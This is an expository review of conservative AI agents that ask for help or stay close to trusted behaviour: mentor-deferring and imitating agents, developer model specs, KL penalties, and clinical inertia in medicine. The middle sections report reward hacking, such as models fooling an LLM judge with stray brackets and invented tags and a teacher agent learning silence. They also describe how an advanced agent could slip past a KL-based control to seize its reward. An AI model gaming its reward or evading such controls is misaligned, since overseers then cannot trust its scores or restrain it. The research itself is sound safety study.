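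This supports keeping the status quo only temporarily and only under certain conditions, one of which is that mistakes are hard to reverse. If the agent could undo a bad result at a total loss of 2 points instead of 12, acting at once would be worth 5.2 points, slightly more than the 5 it gets from checking first. Trying the action would then be a better way to learn about it than checking, as it was in the bandit problem.

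Waiting is also useful only if it produces relevant evidence. In the invented hospital, an agent that waits for another thousand records will learn a lot about raising the dose but almost nothing about lowering it.

Delay can also do harm. Suppose waiting for an answer would be worth 6 points if the answer came immediately, and each hour of delay reduces the value of waiting by 1 point. Waiting three hours is then worth 3 points, which is better than acting at once, but waiting five hours is worth only 1 point, which is worse.

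A bad status quo lowers the value of a check even when the check is instant. Suppose staying put is worth −6 because the patient is getting worse. Acting is still worth 1.2, but if the check gives an unfavourable answer, staying put now saves only 6 points, the difference between −12 and −6. The value of the check therefore falls from 4.8 to 2.4.

Sometimes waiting is the irreversible choice. If a patient's norepinephrine syringe is nearly empty and an agent spends an hour gathering evidence, the patient may die before the evidence can help. In this case the option-value argument favours swapping the syringe first, because that keeps the other choices open.

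### An agent that defers to a mentor

An agent can also ask somebody else to choose. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealised agent that combines this with pessimism. It has a mentor, who could be a human or a policy that people already know to be safe, and who will pick an action whenever the agent requests it. The agent keeps a set of world-models, each a hypothesis about how the environment works, and updates their probabilities as it goes. It also keeps a set of hypotheses about how the mentor behaves. At each step it does the following:

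1. Take the most probable world-models until together they cover a fixed share $\beta$ of its belief, such as 95%.
2. Find the plan with the highest expected reward in the worst of those models.
3. Draw one world-model and one mentor-model at random, in proportion to their probabilities, and calculate how well that mentor would do in that world.
4. If the mentor's result beats the plan's worst case by more than a random margin, or if the worst case is zero, let the mentor choose. Otherwise, follow the plan.

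Pessimism alone would discourage the agent from ever trying anything new, so when its mentor might do much better than its own cautious plan, the agent asks the mentor to choose. The mentor's choices give the agent experience that it wouldn't seek out for itself.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and the probability that it asks goes to zero. They give no limit on how long this takes, and explain that the usual performance bounds are impossible in environments that may contain traps, which are mistakes that no agent can recover from.

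Their safety result concerns events that have never happened before. Take any such event $E$, for example a particular kind of catastrophe. Among the agent's hypotheses is one that matches the real world exactly until $E$ happens, after which all reward is zero for ever. Observation can't count against this hypothesis relative to the truth while $E$ has never occurred, because both make the same predictions. If $\beta$ is high enough, the hypothesis stays in the set that the agent considers, and any plan that causes $E$ has a worst case of zero. The agent picks another plan or asks the mentor. The probability that it never causes $E$ for the first time on its own is at least

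$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{w_E}$$

where $w_E$ is the weight that the agent gave this gloomy hypothesis at the start. If that weight is 0.001, an agent with $\beta = 0.99999$ has at least a 99% chance of never being the first to cause $E$. With $\beta = 0.95$, the formula gives a negative number and guarantees nothing.

The result is attractive because the designers don't have to describe the catastrophe or even think of it, though they do need a hypothesis class that includes the real world and can represent the event. The proof treats good and bad events alike, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not be the first to try a cure, and the mentor has to try it first. If the mentor causes a disaster once, that disaster has a precedent and the theorem no longer rules out a repeat.

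The agent starts from the mentor's habits but can improve on them, at least where the mentor has already tried the alternatives. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, one of which gives a reward of 1 and the other a reward of one half. The agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time, however high $\beta$ is.

### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

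Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe an agent that tries to imitate a demonstrator instead of pursuing a reward, and asks when it isn't sure what the demonstrator would do. The agent considers several models of the demonstrator and takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator.

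For the pump, suppose two models of the clinician's behaviour are still plausible:

| | Raise the dose | Hold it | Lower it | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 25% | 5% | |
| Model B | 90% | 10% | 0% | |
| Imitator | 70% | 10% | 0% | 20% |

The imitator never lowers the dose on its own, because one plausible model assigns that action zero probability. When it asks, the clinician chooses, and the imitator uses that choice to update its models. It asks only because of epistemic uncertainty, which here means disagreement between its models. If both models predicted 70%, 25% and 5%, it would not ask, even though the clinician's next action would still be partly random.

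A model counts as plausible if its probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of itself and every model ranked above it. With a smaller $\alpha$, more models count as plausible, so the agent is safer but asks more questions. If the agent initially assigns probability $w$ to the true model of the demonstrator, that model stays in the plausible set forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$.

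Cohen and colleagues also prove a limit on asking. If $\theta_t$ is the probability that the agent asks at step $t$, and $|A|$ is the number of actions, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^{3}\right]\;\le\; S, \qquad S = \frac{|A|}{\alpha^{3}}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

The sum of the cubes of $\theta_t$ can stay below a fixed number only if $\theta_t$ shrinks towards zero, so questions become rarer but need not stop. For example, if $\theta_t$ fell in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, the sum of its cubes would be finite, but the expected number of questions would still grow without limit. The bound implies that the average rate of asking over the first $t$ steps is at most $(S/t)^{1/3}$.

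With three actions, $w = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.0001$, the constant $S$ is about 7 quadrillion, and the limit on the rate of asking is above 100% until the agent has taken that many steps. Cohen and colleagues suggest letting the demonstrator make every choice at first, so that the agent starts with a better idea of the true model. If that raised $w$ to 0.5, the designer could use $\alpha = 0.005$ with the same 1% risk of losing the true model, and $S$ would fall to about 1.4 billion.

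In the paper's toy experiment, the agent asked far less often than the bound allows. The demonstrator worked for a travel agency with three fussy clients and chose restaurants by four features, such as whether a restaurant had a Michelin star. The agent started with about half a million models of the demonstrator's preferences. A client would quit once the recommendations clearly departed from the right pattern. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the agent asked an average of 487 times per run, or on about 4% of the steps that needed a recommendation, and no client ever quit. The test favoured the method because the true model was always among the candidates and the clients' tastes never changed.

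The main safety theorem limits how likely a bad event becomes when the imitator replaces the demonstrator. If the true model stays in the plausible set, an event that would have been extremely unlikely under the demonstrator is also unlikely under the imitator. However, with the first set of numbers above, the bound falls below 100% even over a single step only for events that the demonstrator would cause with a probability of less than about 1 in $10^{84{,}000}$. The theorem therefore establishes that the protection exists, but the bound is far too loose to certify a real system.

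Neither method is practical in its exact form. Cohen and Hutter offer no tractable algorithm except for very simple classes of world-model. Nobody can compute the imitator exactly if its candidates include every possible program. Cohen and colleagues note that it is computable if the candidates are only programs that run in linear time, though searching all of those is still infeasible. They also acknowledge that no set of models is likely to include an exact model of a real demonstrator.

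Cohen and colleagues describe experiments with cruder versions, in which an agent trains several models to imitate demonstrations and asks for help when their outputs differ, or when a separate model predicts a mistake. These agents needed relatively few demonstrations and made limited errors, but all of them practised in environments that restart after a failure.

The value of asking also depends on what the other person knows. The check in the worked example revealed the truth about the action, while asking a demonstrator reveals what the demonstrator would do. In the hospital with three drugs, an imitator that asked the clinicians would learn to prescribe the usual drug, despite its poor record. Asking is most useful when the other person can answer the agent's question, such as what that person wants or what happened before the agent arrived.

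### What developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI publish long descriptions of how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, January 2026), which applies to its Claude models. It tells Claude to ask for clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity", and lists checking in more than necessary on simple agentic tasks among the habits that make Claude annoying and less useful. But it also says Claude should avoid actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even if someone asks for them. In the worked example, ambiguity makes a mistake more likely and irreversibility makes it more serious, and either can justify asking a question.

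Some of Askell and Carlsmith's guidance favours leaving things as they are without asking. A user who wants one bug fixed probably wants to hear about other bugs, but Claude need not fix those too. The user also wouldn't want Claude to switch to a different programming language. Askell and Carlsmith treat such preferences as part of the request, even though the user never states them. But they don't accept inaction as a safe default. They regard excessive caution as a real risk, and say that failing to help usually has a downside, even when it is the right choice.

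OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that its models increasingly need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. One of the new version's five core values is care, which includes following relevant social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Following such norms is a form of deference to established practice.

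*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes OpenAI's rule that a model should check with the user when it expects that they might not endorse a request on reflection, such as a request to send an angry email. The model may point out what the user has overlooked, but it must not treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made. A capable model could often guess the user's answer correctly, so checking is a deliberate sacrifice of some speed to leave the choice with the user.

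The Spec also tells a model to "treat the side effects of its actions as real" unless explicitly instructed otherwise, even when a task looks like a simulation or a test. Without this rule, an agent that wrongly believes it is in a test could decide to skip a necessary check. Mowshowitz regrets another change, which lets users override the principle of controlling and communicating side effects, when previously nobody could. The change may make little practical difference, depending on how much users could already permit.

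These documents describe how models are intended to behave. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes OpenAI's acknowledgement that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Anthropic gives a similar warning about Claude. OpenAI also builds some caution into the system around the model. Its *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents whose users define what they may do on their own. A separate check takes place before the agents act, and it doesn't depend on an agent noticing that it is uncertain.

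### Asking at the right moments

It is hard to tell from ordinary benchmarks whether agents ask when they should. Liu and colleagues point out that a test that supplies fixed evidence and scores only the final answer can't measure whether an agent would have noticed something missing. Some existing systems can search, reorganise information or run experiments, but Liu and colleagues find that none yet chooses among all three and justifies both acting and stopping.

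One paper proposes giving the same agent the same task under different conditions. In one, the agent is explicitly given the check it needs. In another, the check is available but the agent isn't told when to use it. An agent that succeeds only in the first condition can use evidence but doesn't recognise when it needs more. For the same reason, an agent that does well when a prompt tells it to verify first may not recognise the need to verify on its own. The paper proposes this test but reports no experiments.

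Asking too many questions can take more of the user's time than correcting the mistakes they would prevent. Suppose an agent makes 200 small decisions while preparing a report. Each has a 2% chance of being something the user dislikes, which takes five minutes to correct, and each question takes the user one minute to answer. Asking about every decision would take 200 minutes and save an average of 20. But if one of those decisions would delete the only copy of a file that took 500 minutes to make, a 2% chance of error means an average loss of 10 minutes, so a one-minute question is worth asking. The agent therefore does better to ask about the deletion and make the other 199 decisions itself than to follow one rule for all 200.

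An agent's questions interrupt a person's work as well as taking time to answer. Cohen and colleagues describe a method by Hoque and others that accounts for these interruptions. The agent starts asking when its estimated error rises above one threshold and keeps asking until the estimate falls below a lower one. It asks more questions in total but in fewer sessions, which suits a person who has other work to do.

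Frequent questions can also make the answers worse. A supervisor who gets 200 requests may start approving them without reading them. If they approve everything, the agent learns nothing by asking, but its log will still record that a human approved every step.

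## Whether closeness to trusted behaviour limits harm

When people can't check everything an agent does, its designers can try to limit harm by keeping it close to behaviour they already trust. Developers of language models do this with a KL penalty, which penalises the model for moving away from a reference policy. In offline reinforcement learning, such penalties guard against errors caused by limited data. A language model in training can try any number of answers, but the reward that scores them only roughly matches what people want. The penalty is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which the model earns a high score by exploiting errors in the reward.

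### How developers use the penalty

Training usually starts from a reference model that has learned to predict text and then to imitate examples of good answers. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, is trained to predict which answer they will prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to maximise the same kind of KL-penalised objective as in offline learning, with the reward model's score in place of the Q-value and a penalty coefficient $\beta$ in place of the temperature $\tau$. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains, the score usually arrives at the end of the answer, while each token (a word or part of a word) carries its own share of the penalty. That share is $\beta$ times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the token's new probability to its probability under the reference model, so a token that has become ten times as likely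 adds about $2.3\beta$ to the penalty.

As in offline learning, an outcome that is impossible under the reference stays impossible. But a language model gives almost every text some probability, so it matters more how far an unlikely outcome can rise. If the reference gives an outcome probability $q$ and the new policy gives it $p$, the divergence is at least

$$p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

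The unit is the nat, which comes from using natural logarithms. Solving for $p$ gives the highest probability that each limit allows:

| Limit on total divergence | Outcome that was one in a million | Outcome that was one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| 1 nat | 9.5% | 4.3% |
| 10 nats | 76% | 39% |
| 20 nats | 100% | 74% |

A policy reaches these figures only if it uses its whole allowance for departing from trusted behaviour on one outcome. Maximising reward favours this if the outcome's reward is high enough.

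### A reference that only imitates

The reference is also a model's prediction of what trusted people would do, not their actual behaviour. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this makes the penalty unreliable for controlling an advanced agent.

The argument starts from the fact that KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality. With ordinary distances, two places that are both close to a third can't be far from each other. Suppose trusted people never take a certain action, and a model that imitates them takes it 1% of the time. The people's divergence from the imitator is only about 0.01 nats. An agent that behaves exactly like the imitator has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes does something they never do.

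Training an imitator on human behaviour makes the divergence of human behaviour from the imitator's small. The training penalises the imitator heavily for ruling out things people do, but hardly at all for allowing things they never do. In a new situation, a careful imitator has to allow many actions, because it has no record of how people behave there.

Cohen and colleagues study an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computer program that could have produced the people's behaviour. Each extra bit of length halves a program's initial weight, so simple behaviours keep more probability than complicated ones. The argument then runs as follows:

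1. Take any program that has predicted the people well so far, and any event that hasn't happened yet.
2. Write a second program that behaves identically until the event happens and then pursues the highest possible reward.
3. The two programs have made the same predictions so far, so the data can't favour either. If the second is $n$ bits longer, it still has at least $2^{-n}$ times the weight of the first.
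4. Once the event happens, an agent can behave as the second program would. Its total divergence from the imitator is roughly $n$ bits, or $0.7n$ nats, however long it continues.

Cohen and colleagues prove that a policy with nearly the highest possible reward always exists within a limit of this kind. The limit depends on the length of the program needed to describe the reward, the event and a number that combines the target reward with the probability of the history so far. It doesn't depend on how safe the people were. If the switch took 1,000 extra bits to describe, that would be about 700 nats, or less than 0.001 nats per action over a million actions.

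More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened before. As the data grows, the complexity of the simplest remaining one increases more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so the safe limit hardly rises.

The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but the policy is dangerous only if near-maximal reward requires something people would object to, such as seizing control of the reward, and the agent is capable of finding that plan. The ideal imitator is also impossible to compute, so the theorem doesn't directly describe any existing model.

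Replacing KL divergence with another measure of distance can make the problem worse. One alternative is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Cohen and colleagues prove that with this measure, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the flawed reward, even when the reference is the trusted policy itself.

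### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an open-weight language model. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. A separate model scored each of the student's replies from 0 to 1 for how positive it was, and the agent tried to maximise the total score. Unmodified Mixtral was also the reference for the teacher's behaviour.

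A fixed penalty for divergence was hard to tune. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. Cohen and colleagues therefore built a hard limit into the agent's network that capped its total divergence over a 256-token conversation at 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

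With an allowance of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student tended to respond with empty replies, which counted as neutral and earned 0.5. The teacher's first few empty messages used much of the allowance, but later ones used little, because Mixtral assigns a higher probability to empty messages in a conversation that already contains several. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it used almost the whole allowance on the same strategy, with moderate success.

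GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of conversations. It judged the original Mixtral's teaching better than the 10-nat agent's in 84.7% of comparisons, and better than the 20-nat agent's in 88.7%.

An agent allowed to diverge from its reference model by 10 nats can do in every conversation what the reference does in about one of 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who, like the agent, keeps answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of its reference, Mixtral, but diverged by more than 10 nats from the people Mixtral imitates.

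Making the conversations longer without raising the total allowance reduced the divergence per token. But silence was about as frequent as before when the allowance was 10 nats, and more frequent when it was 20. So a small divergence per token is weak reassurance about an agent that runs for a long time.

In the experiment, the agent used a modest allowance for departing from its reference to settle into silence, a simple behaviour that the reference rarely starts but readily continues. A silent teacher does little harm, and the experiment doesn't establish whether the most rewarding plans are generally simple. Cohen and colleagues propose using the pessimistic imitator from the previous section as the reference, since staying close to it would mean staying at least as close to the people it imitates, but nobody has a practical version.

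### Optimising too far

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) had already measured how true performance changes as a model moves away from its reference. Human judgements are expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then trained language models against the small reward models and tracked the large model's score, which they called the gold score.

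The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the small model's score continued to climb. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score under reinforcement learning closely followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, and this $\beta$ is not the price of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. The score is back where it started at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta}$, which is about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Staying close therefore does limit the damage from a flawed reward, if the designer knows where to stop. Finding the peak requires some measure of true performance, and the reward model was there to save the cost of one.

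In these experiments, the KL penalty worked like stopping training early. Runs with different penalties reached about the same gold score at the same KL distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. They also compared reinforcement learning with generating many answers and keeping the one that the reward model scores highest. Reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence for a similar amount of optimisation, so the same distance can reflect very different amounts of optimisation under the two methods.

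*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that learn directly from people's comparisons without training a separate reward model.

### Rare but enormous errors

Whether a KL penalty can work also depends on how large the errors in the reward can get. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as true quality plus an error. It calls the error heavy-tailed if the probability of large values falls more slowly than any exponential, and light-tailed otherwise.

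Suppose the scoring overrates some answers by $t$ points, and the reference produces them with probability $1/t^3$. An agent that raises this probability to $1/t$ increases its average score by about 1 point. This moves it 0.08 nats from the reference if $t$ is 100, 0.013 nats if $t$ is 1,000 and 0.00003 nats if $t$ is a million. If the agent gave an answer with the million-point error once in every 10,000 answers and left the rest unchanged, its average score would rise by 100 points and it would be about 0.003 nats from the reference.

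Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, an agent can reach any average score with arbitrarily little divergence from the reference, while the true quality of its answers stays about the same as the reference's. If the probability of a $t$-point error were $e^{-t}$ instead, raising that probability to $1/t$ would add about 1 nat of divergence, however large $t$ was. They also prove that if the error and the true quality are light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty can raise true quality without limit.

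They then examined two open reward models. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one model's scores on random text were ambiguous. A search for text with misleadingly high scores from that model found an answer scoring 2.24, against an average of 0.33. The answer was so improbable that giving it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of divergence from the trusted behaviour and raise the average score by only 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, but it found nothing like the extreme errors in the theorem.

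However, light-tailed errors that are independent of quality shouldn't have made Gao and colleagues' gold scores fall. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on quality, so the answers the reward model overrates most also tend to be worse in other ways. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain how well training on human feedback has worked.

### The states an agent reaches

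Small changes in an agent's actions can add up to a large change in the outcome. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give the example of a simulated insulin controller whose reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. At each step, the controller gives only slightly less insulin than its reference policy would, but the patient's blood glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

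They propose to penalise differences in how often the agent visits each combination of state and action, which they call its occupancy measure. Their starting assumption is that the designer's reward, the proxy, has a correlation of $r$ with the true reward across the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. Let $\tilde G$ be the agent's gain over the reference in proxy reward and $G$ its gain in true reward, each measured in standard deviations under the reference. Then

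$$G\ge\frac{1}{r}\left(\tilde G-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. For example, if $r$ is 0.8, the proxy gain is 1 and $\chi^2$ is also 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If $\chi^2$ is 4, the lower bound is −0.25, and the agent may have done worse than the reference. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties on action probabilities generally can't provide a guarantee like this. A designer who wants to use it still has to estimate $r$, which requires some information about the true reward.

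They tested the idea on tasks where the proxy reward was known to lead to bad behaviour. In a traffic simulation that rewarded average speed, for example, self-driving cars blocked the slip roads so that traffic on the motorway could move freely. The table shows the true reward (higher is better). The last two columns both use chi-squared penalties.

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on states and actions visited |
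|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
| Robot watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 |

Penalising the agent for differing from its reference in the actions it took prevented nearly all of the damage, but on two tasks it left the agent no better than the reference. Penalising differences in the states visited allowed a real improvement on the insulin task. These results use the best penalty strength for each method, which a designer couldn't pick without measuring the true reward.

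For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent. They differ when an agent holds a long conversation or uses tools, because each action then affects the situations it faces later. A divergence of 0.01 nats per decision adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 decisions.

### Loosening the penalty in reasoning models

Developers of reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, have often weakened or dropped the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance and partner universities, drops it, arguing that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long reasoning. It also replaces the reward model with a rule that checks whether the final answer is correct, which leaves the model less to exploit. The trained model scored 50% on a mathematics competition, against 30% for a basic version of the method. But the paper breaks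 this gain down by five other changes, so it doesn't show how much dropping the penalty contributed.

The best penalty strength seems to depend on the task. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that a weak penalty, or none, can improve performance in mathematics, while other domains benefit from different strengths. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training easily collapsed without a penalty, and a weight of only 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. A weight this small can stabilise training but does little to protect against a flawed reward.

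Another option is to reset the reference to the current model from time to time. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this while training a model to give shorter answers, so that the model can change gradually without forgetting how to reason. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) tested resets on summaries of Reddit posts, using a strong reward model to compare each trained model's summaries with reference summaries. Resets raised the share rated better than the reference summaries from 62% to 78% for one small model and from 54% to 70% for another, though a third stayed at about 82%. On more general instructions, resets did no better overall than an ordinary KL penalty.

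Resetting the reference to the current model weakens the limit on how far the model can move from where it started. If an outcome starts with a probability of one in a million, a limit of 1 nat allows that probability to rise to 9.5%. After a reset, another nat allows it to rise to about 68%, whereas a single limit of 2 nats from the original model would have allowed only 18%.

Ackermann and colleagues also tried replacing the KL penalty with gradient regularisation, which steers training away from places where a small change to the model would change the reward sharply. Their idea is that errors in a reward often form narrow peaks. They trained small models on school mathematics problems, using either a fixed rule or another language model to check the answers. The table gives the share of test problems solved correctly:

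| How training checked the answers | Model size (parameters) | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 0.5 billion | 3% | 52% | 44% | 56% |
| Fixed rule | 1.5 billion | 38% | 73% | 72% | 76% |
| Language model | 0.5 billion | 3% | 21% | 24% | 41% |
| Language model | 1.5 billion | 38% | 2% | 56% | 68% |

When a fixed rule gave the reward, dropping the KL penalty did not hurt performance and helped the smaller model. When a language model was the judge, the larger model became far worse than before training. Ackermann and colleagues found that models fooled the judge with excess brackets and invented formatting tags. Gradient regularisation performed best throughout, but they warn that it could favour a wrong answer if the reward is wrong over a broad area.

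A KL penalty doesn't always stop a model from exploiting a judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tried penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 with a judge that doesn't reason before scoring. According to a stronger judge, reward hacking was similar at every weight. Improving the reward may reduce the need for the penalty. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), dropping the penalty led to reward hacking with an ordinary reward model but improved results with one trained to give cautious scores.

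Even when a penalty is stated, training may apply a different one. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that a common way of implementing the KL penalty pushes the model in a systematically different direction from the true penalty. DeepSeek-V3.2's developers corrected their own implementation for this reason.

### Which limits bound which harms

A small total KL divergence gives a useful bound on harms that are already fairly common. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, consider wrong answers that an automatic check accepts. If the total divergence from the reference is $K$, the probability of such answers can change by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$. A divergence of 0.02 nats allows a change of up to 10 percentage points, and at 2 nats or more the bound allows any change.

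A penalty doesn't by itself keep $K$ that small. In Moya and colleagues' idealised model of training, where each accepted answer earns 1 point, $K$ can reach $(1-p_0)/\beta$, where $p_0$ is the share of answers accepted at the start and $\beta$ is the penalty weight. If half the answers are accepted at the start and the penalty weight is 0.1, $K$ can reach 5 nats.

Rare harms need a stricter measure than KL divergence. A KL divergence of 0.02 nats still allows a one-in-a-million outcome to rise to about 0.3%, nearly 3,000 times its original probability. Chi-squared divergence penalises such increases more heavily. A chi-squared limit of 1 keeps the probability of the same outcome to about 0.1%. That limit also implies a KL divergence of at most 0.69 nats, but a KL limit of 0.69 nats alone would allow the probability to reach almost 7%. If an agent acts many times, the limit has to cover the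 whole run or the states the agent reaches, not just each action.

Average harm depends on the size of the possible losses as well as their probability. If no loss can exceed $L$, average harm can rise by at most $L\sqrt{K/2}$. If losses are heavy-tailed, no KL limit above zero bounds average harm, by the same calculation as for heavy-tailed rewards.

None of these limits makes the agent improve. Moya and colleagues prove that a method relying only on the automatic check's verdicts cannot guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. Their remedy is to audit some of the accepted answers for correctness and use the results in training.

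## What studies of clinical inertia show

An agent that stays close to an existing policy also repeats that policy's mistakes, so it matters how common those mistakes are. Medical researchers have spent 25 years counting one kind of mistake, in which a patient's treatment stays the same even though their results indicate that it should change.

Phillips and colleagues (2001), in *Clinical inertia*, defined the problem as the "failure of health care providers to initiate or intensify therapy when indicated". They focused on conditions such as high blood pressure, high cholesterol and diabetes. These often have no symptoms, so a measurement may be the only sign that treatment isn't working, and it is generally enough to justify a change. Later writers widened the term to include failing to reduce treatment. Fukuda, Homma and Sagara (2023), in *Clinical inertia in asthma*, for example, count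 asthma drugs that doctors keep prescribing after the patient no longer needs them. Most studies still measure only failures to increase treatment.

### Telling inertia from restraint

It is hard to judge when treatment is "indicated". A doctor who leaves a high reading untreated may be neglecting it, or may know that the patient is frail, reacted badly to the last drug or doesn't want another one. Vatri, Faggiano and colleagues (2026), in *Therapeutic Inertia in Lipid-Lowering Treatment*, call the justified cases "appropriate inertia". Medical records often leave out the doctor's reason, so the measured rate of inertia depends on how researchers handle cases where none is recorded.

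Wan, Moy and colleagues (2024), in *Treatment intensification and therapeutic inertia of antihypertensive therapy*, followed 6,956 patients with type 2 diabetes and high blood pressure for an average of 2.5 years at public clinics in one Malaysian state. All the patients started with a blood pressure reading of at least 140/90 mm Hg, and the researchers also used a second reading.

| What happened | Share of patients |
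|---|---|
| The clinic added a drug | 29.8% |
| No added drug, and the second reading was below 140/90 ("appropriate inaction") | 31.6% |
| No added drug, and the second reading was still high (inertia) | 38.6% |

Without the second reading, the study would have put the rate of inertia at almost 70%. Even 38.6% may be too high, because the registry didn't record doses or whether patients took their tablets. A doctor who doubled the dose of an existing drug appears to have done nothing. Wan and colleagues reply that 2.5 years is long enough to reach the maximum dose and then add another drug. Their definition also understates inertia in one respect, because it counts a drug added after two years of high readings as intensification.

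A change of treatment can be inadequate. Vatri and colleagues describe a patient with recent acute coronary disease whose LDL cholesterol, the kind that builds up in artery walls, is 68 mg/dL against a target of 55. The doctor doubles the dose of a statin, the standard cholesterol drug, which lowers the level by only about 6%, to 64. Adding a second drug, ezetimibe, would probably lower it by about 25%, to 51. The doctor's choice would pass an audit that checked only whether treatment changed, but Vatri and colleagues class it as inertia.

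The measured rate of clinical inertia also depends on the target. When a new guideline lowers the cholesterol target, some patients who met the old one are newly counted as undertreated, although their doctors have not changed what they do.

### How often treatment stays the same, and for how long

For diabetes, the usual measure is HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the past two or three months. Guidelines recommend testing often and increasing treatment in steps until the patient reaches the target. In *Clinical inertia in type 2 diabetes management in a middle-income country*, Wan, Moy and colleagues (2020) measured how long clinics took to increase treatment for 7,646 Malaysian patients who had an HbA1c of 7% or more and weren't yet on insulin. The median time until a clinic added a tablet or started insulin was between 1.3 and 2.3 years. The range is wide because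 the registry sampled patients at random each year, so it often missed the year in which treatment changed.

Doctors did respond to how ill the patients were. With an HbA1c of 9% or more, the median delay was 0.8 to 1.5 years. But for patients already taking two or three kinds of diabetes tablet, it was 1.9 to 3 years. *Clinical Inertia in the Management of Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus*, a systematic review, includes another study with a median delay of more than seven years.

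In *Clinical inertia in cardiovascular risk management*, Abellán Alemán, Sánchez-Rubio Lezcano and colleagues (2026) followed 711 high-risk patients in nine Spanish regions for 90 days. Doctors left treatment unchanged for 49% of the patients with uncontrolled blood pressure, 31% of those with uncontrolled diabetes and 38% of those with uncontrolled cholesterol. Persistent failure to take prescribed drugs can't explain this, because patients who did that had left the study. One stated aim of the study was to correct inertia by intensifying treatment, so inertia may be more common in ordinary practice. But nobody recorded the doctors' reasons, and some of the unchanged prescriptions were probably justified.

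Vatri and colleagues put the usual rate of clinical inertia in cholesterol treatment at roughly 30% to 50% for people who have had heart disease. In one Italian group of 1,074 patients whose cholesterol was above target, doctors proposed no change in treatment for 51%. The patients at the highest risk, who had the lowest targets, were less likely than the others to have their treatment stepped up.

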